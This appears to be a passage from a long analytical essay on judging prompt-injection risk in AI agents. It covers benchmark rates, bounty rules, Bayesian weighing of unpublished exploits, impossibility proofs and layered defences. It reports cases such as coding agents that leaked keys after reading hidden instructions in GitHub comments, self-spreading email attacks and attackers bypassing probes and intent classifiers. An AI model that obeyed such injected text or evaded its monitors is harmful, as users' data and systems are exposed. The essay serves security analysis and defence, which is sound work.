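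Most combinations are harmless, and practitioners know roughly which ones to worry about. Willison looks for systems that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. In *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) writes that preventing that last step is still the biggest challenge in designing agents. Each of the data thefts described above sent data out through a route that the product's designers had overlooked or considered safe, and testing the model alone would have missed that route.

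Benchmarks can also stop measuring too soon. IronCore Labs' *Prompt laundering* describes a series of hostile emails to an OpenClaw assistant running GPT-5.4. The model recognized many of them as attacks, and left the decision to the user when it was unsure. But the tester noticed that the assistant was copying parts of the attacks into its daily memory files, which it keeps so it can understand later references to past events. A benchmark that checked only what the assistant did on reading each email would have counted those attacks as failed, even though the assistant had saved the attacker's text in its own notes.

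This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark's rate as the rate for a finished product. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the trend, since models could be improving in the neglected settings too. To find out, testers would need to change only the model in a product and count the failures as well as the successes. PromptArmor came close when it switched Microsoft's agent to Opus 4.7, but the default setting could already choose that model, so there was no clean comparison with an older one.

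PromptArmor's later benchmark, FrontierBreach, does more to connect exploits with attack success rates, because it runs attacks modelled on real ones against many models. Three of the eight model families clearly improved, and one clearly got worse.

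## How to weigh exploits that are not published

Suppose a researcher announces that a new model is easy to hijack but keeps the attack private, while the model's developer publishes an attack success rate close to zero from a test that is also private. Someone deciding whether to let the model read company email can't check either claim, and may believe whichever side they already trusted. It would be better to ask how likely each side would have been to make its claim if the claim were false.

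### Outsiders can't rerun either side's tests

OpenAI's hardest published test depends on GPT-Red, its automated attacker, which Wallace and colleagues describe as internal-only. Yin and colleagues note that OpenAI has not released the model or its training details. Anthropic also keeps its 129 browser scenarios private. An outsider who doubts OpenAI's 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, or Anthropic's zero for Opus 5 with auto mode on, can attack the same products but can't repeat the tests.

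Evidence from attackers is just as hard to repeat. Kurakin and colleagues report that almost none of the published adaptive attackers can be run against a new frontier model, because most research teams share neither their code nor their attacking models. They count one exception, a weak attacker called Siren that Meta's researchers released. The September paper by Yin and colleagues also links to its code, so there may now be two. The same shortage kept even Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, from testing Gemini against most published attackers.

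Anyone can buy the product and try to break it, so a developer who publishes a low attack success rate runs some risk that outsiders will show it to be misleading. Outsiders can't refute a researcher's claim to have an unpublished exploit in the same way, because failing to find the exploit doesn't show that it doesn't exist. But the developer can change the product at any time, and after that even an honest researcher may be unable to show that the attack used to work.

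### Why people keep attacks and tests private

An attack that steals email through a popular assistant is dangerous until the developer has dealt with it, so researchers usually give the developer time before publishing. With ordinary software bugs, the wait ends when a fix is available, but with prompt injection it often has no clear end, because a developer can make an attack less likely to work without removing the weakness behind it. A careful researcher may therefore have good reason to withhold the exact text of an attack indefinitely.

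OpenAI similarly says it keeps GPT-Red private because it trained the model to be malicious and doesn't want attackers to have it. Developers also have a reason to keep test scenarios private, since a published scenario can end up in training data and no longer be a valid test.

Other reasons for withholding details are less respectable. A researcher can get attention, and a security firm can get customers, by announcing an attack without revealing that it worked only twice in 300 tries. Keeping a test private can likewise hide that its scenarios were easy or that its attacks resembled the ones used in training. People withhold details for both honest and self-serving reasons, so withholding them is poor evidence of either motive.

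### What the bounty rules allow and reward

Many developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws privately, and their rules explain some of the secrecy. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until it has confirmed the flaw in writing. It says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for confirming the flaw.

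Under these rules, a researcher who posts that they have broken Claude and will give details later has received Anthropic's confirmation, stayed outside the programme or broken its terms. It helps to ask which, because confirmation would make the claim much more credible. Researchers who follow the rules say nothing while a report is pending, so their attacks become public later than those of people who ignore the rules.

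Anthropic requires a working proof of concept with reproducible steps. It excludes jailbreaks and other problems with what a model says, although it accepts reports of those by email. Its policy doesn't mention prompt injection by name. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks but explicitly covers prompt injection by third parties, subject to its 50% reproducibility rule.

Google's AI bug bounty program seems to pay for the harm a prompt injection causes, not for the injection itself. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope, but the qualifying examples in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends the attacker a summary of someone's email. According to SecurityWeek, Google offers up to $20,000 for attacks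 that change a victim's account or data in its flagship products, and up to $15,000 for theft of sensitive data.

A payment from one of these programmes is therefore good evidence that an attack did something the developer considers harmful, but the lack of a payment is much weaker evidence that it did not. A researcher who shows that a model obeys harmless instructions from a stranger may not qualify for a reward, though Kurakin and colleagues would count that as a successful attack.

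### Private claims that others later checked

The engineer Aonan Guan, with help from two Johns Hopkins researchers, found a way to hijack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The agents read titles and comments that strangers had written on GitHub, followed instructions hidden in them, and posted secret access keys where the attacker could read them.

Guan reported the attack to Anthropic privately in October 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100 in November. GitHub first called the report a known issue that it "could not reproduce", then paid $500 the following March. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies eventually confirmed the findings.

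A developer's failure to reproduce an attack is weak evidence against it, as GitHub's first response shows. If an attack works 30% of the time, someone who tries it three times has a 34% chance of seeing it fail every time. The size of a bounty is also a poor guide to severity, since Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw near the top of the severity scale.

Neither The Next Web nor SecurityWeek reports how many attempts the confirmed attacks took, so they don't establish a success rate. Guan told SecurityWeek that the method still works in principle against Anthropic's agent, because Anthropic had blocked only one of the tools it used. That may well be right, but Guan had not attempted a full attack after the fix.

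A well-known exploit claim from outside AI appears to have been overstated. In October 2025, a researcher was scheduled to demonstrate a $1 million attack on WhatsApp at Pwn2Own, a contest in which people break into products on stage. The attack would supposedly take over a device without the victim clicking anything. SecurityWeek's *$1M WhatsApp Hack Flops* (2025) reports that the researcher withdrew, citing concerns that the exploit wasn't ready to demonstrate publicly, and agreed to disclose the findings privately. WhatsApp then said that it had received two low-risk bugs and that neither would let an attacker run code.

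WhatsApp had an obvious interest in saying so, and the researcher had signed an agreement that prevented a detailed reply. But a researcher is much more likely to give up a chance at $1 million if the exploit doesn't work than if it does. Less famous entries fail too. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (Childs, 2025) lists another withdrawal on the contest's final day and a team that couldn't get its exploit working in time.

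Sometimes both sides agree on what happened but dispute what it means. In November 2025, SquareX, a browser security firm, said that an attacker could use a hidden interface in Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, to run commands on a user's computer. The attack was not prompt injection, and SquareX installed a malicious browser extension by hand to demonstrate it. Perplexity called the work "fake security research" but blocked the method, according to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. The two companies mainly disputed whether a real attacker could get far enough to use the interface. Perplexity's fix doesn't settle that, because a cautious company may block an attack it considers unrealistic.

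### The likelihood ratio

The method for weighing such reports comes from probability theory. The likelihood ratio of a report is

P(report, if the claim is true) / P(report, if the claim is false)

A ratio of 1 means the report is no evidence either way. To use the ratio, a reader starts with the odds of the claim before the report, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Then

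odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

People often notice that a researcher with a devastating attack would probably announce it, but forget to ask how often someone without one would make the same claim.

The result depends on the exact claim. The table covers two claims about a new model, using only illustrative numbers. The first is that at least one injection works against the model. The second, much stronger claim is that an attack works in most runs against the product as sold, with its default safeguards on.

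| Claim and report | Probability before | Chance of report if true | Chance of report if false | Ratio | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some attack works; bare announcement | 95% | 50% | 10% | 5 | 99% |
| A reliable attack works; bare announcement | 10% | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 12% |
| A reliable attack works; detailed report with a witness | 10% | 20% | 1% | 20 | 69% |

In the second row, the chance of the report if the claim is false is high because an unreliable attack almost certainly exists, and someone who had found one could write the same announcement. In the third row, the researcher names the product version, reports how many fresh runs succeeded and has a neutral expert watch. Few people could produce that report without a reliable attack, so it raises the probability that the claim is true from 10% to 69%.

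The number of people testing a model also affects how much weight an announcement deserves. Suppose 200 people test it independently, and each has a 5% chance of announcing success if a reliable attack exists and a 2% chance if none does. An announcement from one person chosen in advance is 2.5 times as likely if a reliable attack exists. But the chance that at least one of the 200 announces success is above 99.9% if a reliable attack exists and about 98% if none does. News that somebody has broken the model is therefore only slightly more likely when a reliable attack exists.

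The starting probability should depend on how much a report was checked before it reached the reader. Reports of software bugs vary widely in reliability. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, suspended their paid bounty in January 2026 after what its creator called an "explosion in AI slop reports", according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for similar reasons.

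The bugs that Claude models find in open-source software are at the other extreme. Anthropic (2026) reports that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by 2 November. That figure includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The reviewed findings came from almost 38,000 candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes those that seem most serious, so the rate for the rest could be lower. Neither example gives a starting probability for prompt injection, but a private claim that experts have reviewed should get a higher one than an anonymous post.

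### Why another exploit changes little

Developers and their critics already agree that attacks on current models exist, so one more report can only raise confidence in the table's first claim from 95% to 99%. A tenth exploit therefore gives a well-informed reader almost no new reason to worry, and a developer who admits that it works concedes very little.

Evidence about the effort behind an attack, its reliability and its reach is more useful. Effort includes the failed attempts, skill and computing power that went into finding the attack. Reliability is how often the finished attack works in fresh runs. Reach covers which products it works on and what the attacker needs beforehand, which SquareX and Perplexity disputed.

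A researcher can usually publish how much effort an attack took and how well it works without giving away the attack. For example, a post might say that two people spent 40 hours and 900 attempts on a named product, that the finished attack worked in 17 of 20 fresh runs with default safeguards on, and that it also worked on one competing product. No attacker could do much with that information. If a researcher withholds both the wording and the number of attempts, safety explains only why the wording is missing.

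To say anything about the trend, the researcher would also need to report how much effort it took to break the previous model. If the previous model took 50 attempts and the new one took 900, the exploit is evidence of progress as well as of a remaining weakness.

### The same test for a published zero

When a developer reports no successful attacks, the relevant comparison is between the chance of a zero if the model is robust and the chance of a zero if it is vulnerable. A robust model would almost always produce a zero. A vulnerable one would also produce a zero if the attacker was too weak to find the vulnerability. If w is the probability that the attacker was too weak, and z is the chance that a strong attacker would still fail by bad luck, then

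P(zero, if the model is vulnerable) = w + (1 − w)z

As another illustration, suppose z is 1%. If there is a 50% chance that the attacker was too weak (w), a vulnerable model has about a 50% chance of scoring zero, and the likelihood ratio is only about 2. A reader who started at 50% confidence that the model was robust should move to about 66%. If w is 5%, the ratio is about 17, and the reader should move to about 94%. More attempts by the same attacker reduce z but not w, so they add little evidence of robustness when the attacker's strength is unknown.

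A failed attack can be badly misleading about a model's robustness. Yin and colleagues reported no successes against GPT-5.6 Luna, but a better-trained attacker then broke it in most cases. A failure can mislead even when the attacker is known to have broken another model. Yin and colleagues trained one version of their attacker on GPT-4o-mini before moving it to Luna, where it broke only 1.4% of the test cases within ten attempts. Another version, with the same attacking model and training method but GPT-5-nano as its first practice target, broke 87.5%. A reader who knew that the weaker attacker had been trained successfully on GPT-4o-mini could easily have taken the 1.4% as proof that Luna was robust.

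The best check on an attacker's strength is whether it can break a target about as well protected as the one that scored zero. The attackers in Anthropic's browser test partly pass this check. Their attacks were strong enough to break most scenarios on Opus 4.8 without safeguards. With auto mode on, they had almost no success even against Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, so there is little evidence that these attackers could beat auto mode on any model. The zero for Opus 5 would be stronger evidence of robustness if Anthropic showed that the red-teamers had practised against auto mode and sometimes beaten it.

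### Which details make a claim credible

The harder a detail would be to supply if the claim were false, the more credibility it adds. Naming the model and version is weak evidence because anyone can do it, but a claim without them is too vague to test. Reporting that the attack beat the default safeguards in 17 of 20 runs is somewhat better evidence, because a researcher making a false claim would have to lie about specifics, not just exaggerate.

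An exploit is much harder to fake in front of a neutral witness, so contests can let outsiders trust that an exploit worked without seeing how. Pwn2Own's Berlin contest in May 2026 had a category for coding agents (Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026). The contest's organiser, Zero Day Initiative, reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day Two Results* (2026) that one entrant earned $30,000 for exploiting the coding agent Cursor. Another succeeded on stage against Claude Desktop but earned only $10,000 because the bug was already known.

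A successful exploit on stage does not show how often the attack fails, and an exploit against an agent need not be a prompt injection. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) traces the weaknesses in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to overpowered developer tools and misplaced trust between agents and users. These weaknesses are partly faults in the products, and a more robust model might not remove them.

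A developer's acknowledgement is strong evidence because it goes against the developer's interest. The same is true of a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws, when the developer issues it. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic assigned CVE-2026-54316 to a prompt injection flaw in Claude Code. But none of the three companies issued a CVE for Guan's attacks, so a missing CVE is very weak evidence against a claim. An acknowledgement, a CVE and a bounty payment often come from one decision by one company, in which case multiplying a separate likelihood ratio for each would count the same evidence several times.

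Researchers can also publish a hash of a document describing an exploit before they reveal it. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a document. Changing even one character of the document changes the hash completely, and it is impractical to recover a long document from its hash. When the researcher releases the document, anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the published one.

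Anthropic does this for the software bugs Claude finds. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hashed document includes the bug's description, the steps to reproduce it and a second hash of the proof of concept. By 2 November the public ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. Without this rule, someone could publish hundreds of hashed guesses, reveal the few that turned out to be right and delete the rest.

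A hash proves that the document existed when the hash appeared, but not that the attack in it worked. The date also needs an independent record. Anthropic notes that the "date committed" in its ledger comes from its own records and can be earlier than when it computed or first listed the hash. For a withheld injection, the most useful document would include the model version, the number of runs and a log of every result, including failures. A developer could also hash a private test before running a new model on it, and later let an auditor confirm that nobody had dropped the scenarios where the model did badly.

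The table lists details from the easiest to the hardest to supply for a false claim. The weights apply to withheld exploits.

| Detail | Question about a withheld exploit | Question about a published figure | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model and product version | Which version did the attack work on, and on what date? | Does the figure apply to the version on sale, at the settings customers use? | Weak, but others need it to check the claim |
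| Hash published beforehand | Did the hash appear publicly before the fix, and does it cover the results as well as the text? | Did the developer fix the scenarios and scoring before testing the model? | Weak alone |
| Safeguards on | Did the attack beat the default protections or only the bare model? | Which protections were on, and do all customers have them? | Moderate |
| Number of attempts | How many attempts did it take to find, and how often did the finished attack work in fresh runs? | How many attempts did each scenario get, and could the same attacker break a similarly protected target? | Moderate |
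| Harm achieved | What did the agent actually do, and what access did the attacker need first? | What counted as a success, and which harms did the test leave out? | Moderate, or strong if others can see the result |
| CVE or bounty payment | Did the developer pay or issue a CVE, and for which harm? | Does the developer pay outsiders to break this product, and does it publish what they find? | Strong if present, almost none if absent |
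| Developer's acknowledgement | Has the developer confirmed the attack or only blocked it? | Has a competitor or critic obtained a similar figure? | Strong |
| Neutral witness | Did someone with no stake in the result watch the attack work from a fresh start? | Did an outside body choose the attacks, run the test and see all the results? | Strong, especially if the witness counted failures |

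## When falling rates still leave a system insecure

Suppose an email assistant fails on only one of 10,000 possible hostile emails, but fails on that one every time. If those emails arrive at random, the assistant fails 0.01% of the time, and most people would call it reliable. An attacker who has found the right email succeeds every time, so a security engineer who accepts the 0.01% figure would still call the assistant insecure.

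Practitioners and vendors reach different verdicts because they use different standards. Reliability depends on an agent's average probability of failure across the inputs it normally receives, while security depends on its highest probability of failure on any input an attacker can find and deliver. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* argues that developers train language models for the average case, but security depends on the extreme outliers.

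The Decoder reported in a headline that Opus 4.5 resists prompt injection better than its rivals but "still falls to strong attacks alarmingly often." Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 33.6% with ten. The comparison with rivals is useful for choosing between models, but someone deciding whether to connect a mailbox would notice how quickly attackers' success rate rose with more attempts.

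Security is also a matter of degree. An attacker who has to test the 10,000 emails one by one needs about 5,000 attempts on average. If the vendor closes accounts after 50 failures, that may deter a thief who hopes to gain a few hundred dollars. But the attacker has to find a working email only once, and can then send it to every customer.

### What the impossibility results prove

Schneier's claim that prevention is impossible "in the general case" rests on a paper that the post links to but doesn't name. The commenter who objected to that paper also thought a different kind of model might avoid the problem. Several papers argue that prevention is impossible, but they prove something narrower than "in the general case" suggests.

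Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers, which are programs that rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. They prove that no wrapper can do all of the following:

- give similar prompts similar rewrites (continuity)
- leave every safe prompt unchanged (utility preservation)
- make every prompt safe (completeness)

The proof gives each prompt a danger score and counts the prompt as safe if its score is below a threshold. It assumes that the score changes smoothly and that the space of prompts has no gap between safe and unsafe prompts. The wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged and is continuous, so it must also leave some prompt on the boundary unchanged. That prompt's score equals the threshold, so it doesn't count as safe, and the wrapper has failed to make every prompt safe. Bhatt and colleagues checked their theorems with the proof checker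 Lean.

A prompt exactly on the threshold is only a borderline case, though, and far less serious than a stolen mailbox. Bhatt and colleagues need a further assumption to show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through. Near the boundary, the danger score must rise in some direction at a rate greater than ℓ(K + 1), where K limits how far apart the wrapper can push two similar prompts and ℓ limits how fast the score changes as the wrapper moves a prompt. They found that this condition held in the only two models they tested that had any unsafe prompts.

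Continuity is the assumption that matters most in practice. A filter that blocks some emails and passes others jumps between two outcomes, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also exclude training the model, changing its architecture, filtering its output and asking a person to review its actions, which together cover most of what developers rely on. A separate result for finite sets of prompts doesn't need continuity, but it shows only that a complete defence must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one, which does little harm if one of them was an attack. *The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (2026), a guide to securing OpenAI's Codex, therefore overstates these results when it cites them to argue that any single layer, even a fine-tuned classifier, "will eventually fail".

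A second argument is closer to how agents work. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email whose sender requests a travel refund and claims that the department head has approved it. The agent should pay only if the claim is true, but the email looks the same either way. If the agent pays with probability q, it pays fraudulent requests with probability q and refuses legitimate ones with probability 1 − q. These two error rates add to 1, so training can reduce one only by increasing the other.

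The agent can avoid this trade-off by checking the claim, for example by looking up the approval or asking the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that an agent will always face claims it can't check, since that depends on the deployment. They say defences aren't futile, but they expect such claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

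In the main experiment, a user asked an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 only to read email, and the attacker tried to make it send one. Ordinary emails that claimed some authority succeeded 0.67% of the time. An attacker that could read the assistant's instructions and revise its emails succeeded 96.7% of the time. Most of that gain came before any revision, since the attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. The 96.7% figure measures how often the attacker got the assistant to send an email, which is a much smaller harm than theft.

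Another of their experiments is more encouraging. With no attacker present, GPT-5.4 sent an unauthorised email to an outsider in 34% of scenarios because the request arrived alongside an authorised one. When the user stated that outside emails needed approval, the rate fell to zero, and GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%. The clear instruction removed much of the ambiguity, but real users often give vague instructions.

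*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) comes closest to Schneier's claim. It proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same internal space without enforcing a separation between them. The proof doesn't cover models that do enforce one. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* calls injection "an unsolvable problem", but acknowledges that nobody knows whether a model could take commands and untrusted text through one channel and still be immune.

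Other impossibility results concern jailbreaks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses cryptographic assumptions to argue that filtering can be computationally intractable. One tool is the time-lock puzzle, a message that takes a set amount of computing to open, so a filter with less computing time than the model can't open a message that the model can. *LLM Censorship* (2023) cites an earlier theorem that if a model can misbehave with any probability above zero, some prompt will make it misbehave badly. That theorem doesn't carry over directly to prompt injection, because the attacker writes only part of what the model reads.

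None of these results shows that practical prevention is impossible, because none shows how hard a successful attack is to find. Anyone could break modern encryption by guessing every key, but it is secure because that would take far too long. Systems could in principle become secure against prompt injection in the same way. But cryptographers can estimate how much work an attack needs, while developers know only how much work their own attackers have needed so far. A better attacker can quickly lower that figure, as Yin and colleagues found with GPT-5.6 Luna.

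### What the official statements concede

Companies that report falling rates have also said that the problem may persist. OpenAI said this in December 2025, according to The Decoder. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote for Google in April that injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes the same view.

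These statements are about complete prevention, so they are compatible with steady improvement. Gavish also reports, without giving figures, that training has reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini. But the statements do imply that a low published rate is not a sign that the problem will soon be over.

OpenAI's comparison with scams works in most respects, since banks can't stop people from being fooled but can limit how much a fooled customer loses. It works less well for attacks that spread widely, because a story that fools one person may not fool the next, while every customer of an AI product may be using the same model.

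### Lower rates and more hostile content

Users and developers may also disagree about the trend because an attack success rate leaves out how many attacks there are. If agents read N hostile items in a year and a share s of them succeed, the expected number of successful attacks is N × s.

| | Hostile items read | Success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
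| Second year | 2,000,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 |

If the attack success rate falls tenfold while the amount of hostile content that agents read grows twentyfold, successful attacks double. The effect on the typical user depends on why hostile content grew. Each person's risk has fallen tenfold if twenty times as many people now use agents, but it has doubled if the same people's agents now read twenty times as much hostile content.

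A company can use the formula for repeated attempts to work out how low an attack success rate it needs. Suppose its agents read 1,000 hostile emails a year and each email has an independent chance of succeeding. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one successful attack in the year is 63%. At 0.01%, it is 10%. To keep it below 1%, the company needs a success rate of about 0.001%. By the rule of three, a tester would need some 300,000 independent attempts without a success to show that a rate is that low. Anthropic's July coding test had 8,000 attempts. These figures are rough, because many real attack emails would be copies of one another and so not independent.

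Anthropic used the same reasoning when it launched Opus 4.5, writing that a 1% attack success rate in its browser extension "still represents meaningful risk." It explained that browsing increases exposure because every page, advertisement and embedded document could carry an attack.

### Wider permissions, greater harm

The harm from each successful attack can also change. If the average successful attack costs h, the expected loss is N × s × h. In the example above, suppose users also give their agents access to payments, and the average loss per successful attack rises from $100 to $1,000. The total loss then grows from $100,000 to $2 million, even though each attack is one-tenth as likely to succeed.

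*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) describes injection as the first of seven stages in an attack. The attacker then gains more privileges, explores what the agent can reach, makes the attack persist, sends it new instructions, spreads it to other systems and does the intended damage. An agent that can only summarise a document allows few of these stages. Long-term memory lets an attack survive after the user deletes the hostile email, and permission to send messages lets it spread. *Prompt injection is not the new SQL injection* (Heaton, 2026) mentions a demonstration in which an email copied itself from one AI assistant's inbox to another's and stole data along the way.

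Self-copying attacks are one case where a lower success rate can help more than proportionally. If a hijacked assistant emails 200 others and 1% of them follow the instructions, each hijacking leads to two more on average and the attack spreads. At 0.1%, the average falls to 0.2 and the attack dies out. But the spread depends on the success rate of that particular email, which could be far above a benchmark's average if the assistants all run the same model. Limiting how many messages an assistant may send without approval would slow the attack whatever the model does.

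### What attackers are actually doing

Evidence of attacks outside tests is growing, but most of it shows attempts rather than successful attacks. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that the security firm Check Point recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detections of indirect prompt injection between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed.

A detection means only that a program flagged some text, not that an agent read the text, followed it or did any damage. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would report a share of 1% even with no attacks. A constant error rate wouldn't produce a fivefold rise, so something changed, but it could have been the number of attacks, the detector, the mix of customers or the amount of testing by researchers. The count also leaves out attacks the detector missed, which may be the ones most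 likely to succeed.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for use against AI agents. This suggests that they expect the attacks to be profitable, but it is weak evidence of how often the attacks work. Masnick and Moody (2026) describe a litigant without a lawyer who hid instructions to AI tools in court filings and hid more after being caught. Attempts like this are easiest to find when they fail, because a hidden instruction that works may never be noticed.

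The best evidence that working agents act on untrusted text comes from a test by an Israeli startup, described in an account that Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*. The startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms, looking at files that websites publish for AI models to read. It found 120 files that pointed to software packages or domain names nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and put up packages that would contact their server when run. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server within an hour, and a few dozen more machines followed. The researchers found from their records that coding agents, including Claude and Codex, were involved.

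Those were real companies, and a criminal could have registered the same names. But the case isn't a typical injection, because nobody had planted hostile instructions in the files. It also provides no success rate, since we don't know how many agents read the files and installed nothing.

### Designing for an injection that works

Many practitioners conclude that companies should set an agent's permissions as if an injection will sometimes succeed. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that data theft requires private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, so removing any one of them prevents it. Meta's "Rule of Two" makes this a policy by allowing an agent that works without human approval to have no more than two of the three. For coding agents that run unattended, Willison recommends an isolated environment, restricted network access, monitoring,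 and no access to passwords or cloud credentials.

Such limits help because they don't depend on recognising an attack. According to *The Prompt Injection Impossibility*, Codex by default can write only to the current project's files and has no network access. An attacker who persuades the model to upload a file still has to get past the operating system. An instruction telling the agent not to upload files offers much weaker protection, because the model might ignore it.

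Limits on permissions can fail too. SmarterArticles describes research by Will Vandevanter of the security firm Trail of Bits, who got agents to run hostile code through commands that their developers had approved as safe. The agents checked each command's name but not its options. Strict limits also make agents less useful. An assistant that can't both read outside email and send replies can't do much of what people want, and if it asks permission for everything, its user may get into the habit of clicking "yes".

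### What independent safeguards would require

Developers reply that several imperfect safeguards can together leave a risk small enough to accept. Boris Cherny of Anthropic has said that combining training, probes on incoming content and a classifier that checks the agent's intent could reduce the success rate of unseen attacks to approximately zero. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 scenarios ten times each, and that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. By the rule of three, zero successes in 72 scenarios is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. Johann Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi, later broke auto mode with a targeted attack, and he advises people to isolate and monitor their agents even with such safeguards.

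The reasoning behind layers is sound if their failures are independent. Suppose the model follows 5% of attacks, the probes miss 10% and the classifier misses 10%. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together in 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.05%, of attacks. In general, though, the probability is

P(model fails) × P(probes fail, if the model fails) × P(classifier fails, if both fail)

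If 5% of attacks fool the model, and those attacks also get past each of the two other layers half the time, then 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25%, of attacks get through. That is 25 times the rate if the layers failed independently, although each layer could look just as good when tested alone.

In Anthropic's July results, turning on the probes cut successful attacks on Opus 5 by about two thirds in coding and about half on graphical interfaces, so the probes missed roughly a third to a half of the attacks that had got past the model. To judge whether the probes fail independently of the model, we would also need to know what share of all attacks they miss. If that share is about the same, the failures are independent and the probes are weak. If it is 5%, attacks that get past the model are much more likely than others to get past the probes.

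Safeguards are more likely to fail independently if they use different information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's classifiers on pairs of emails, where one email in each pair claimed an authority that the user hadn't granted. The classifiers were given only the email, and they told the two apart about as well as chance would. A safeguard that compares the agent's next action with the user's original request is more likely to catch such an attack. If it never reads the hostile email, the email's wording can't mislead it.

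The safeguards also need to learn from different attacks. According to Gavish, Google generates variants of the attacks in a central catalogue, then uses this synthetic data to retrain its classifiers, refine the instructions of its model-based defences and harden Gemini itself. This responds efficiently to known attacks, but a kind of attack missing from the catalogue could get past all three. Google also uses fixed rules, such as asking the user to confirm an action, which can work even when every other layer misses the attack. It tests each improvement by running the whole system with and without it. This is the right way to measure what a layer adds, but the test attacks come from the same synthetic data.

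Finally, an attacker who can practise against the whole product will look for attacks that beat every layer at once. Even if the layers fail independently and only 0.05% of attempts get through, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 2,000 independent attempts. Vendors can still set a hard limit, such as a cap on payments, on what the agent may do after every layer has failed, so that a customer can decide whether the worst likely loss is acceptable.
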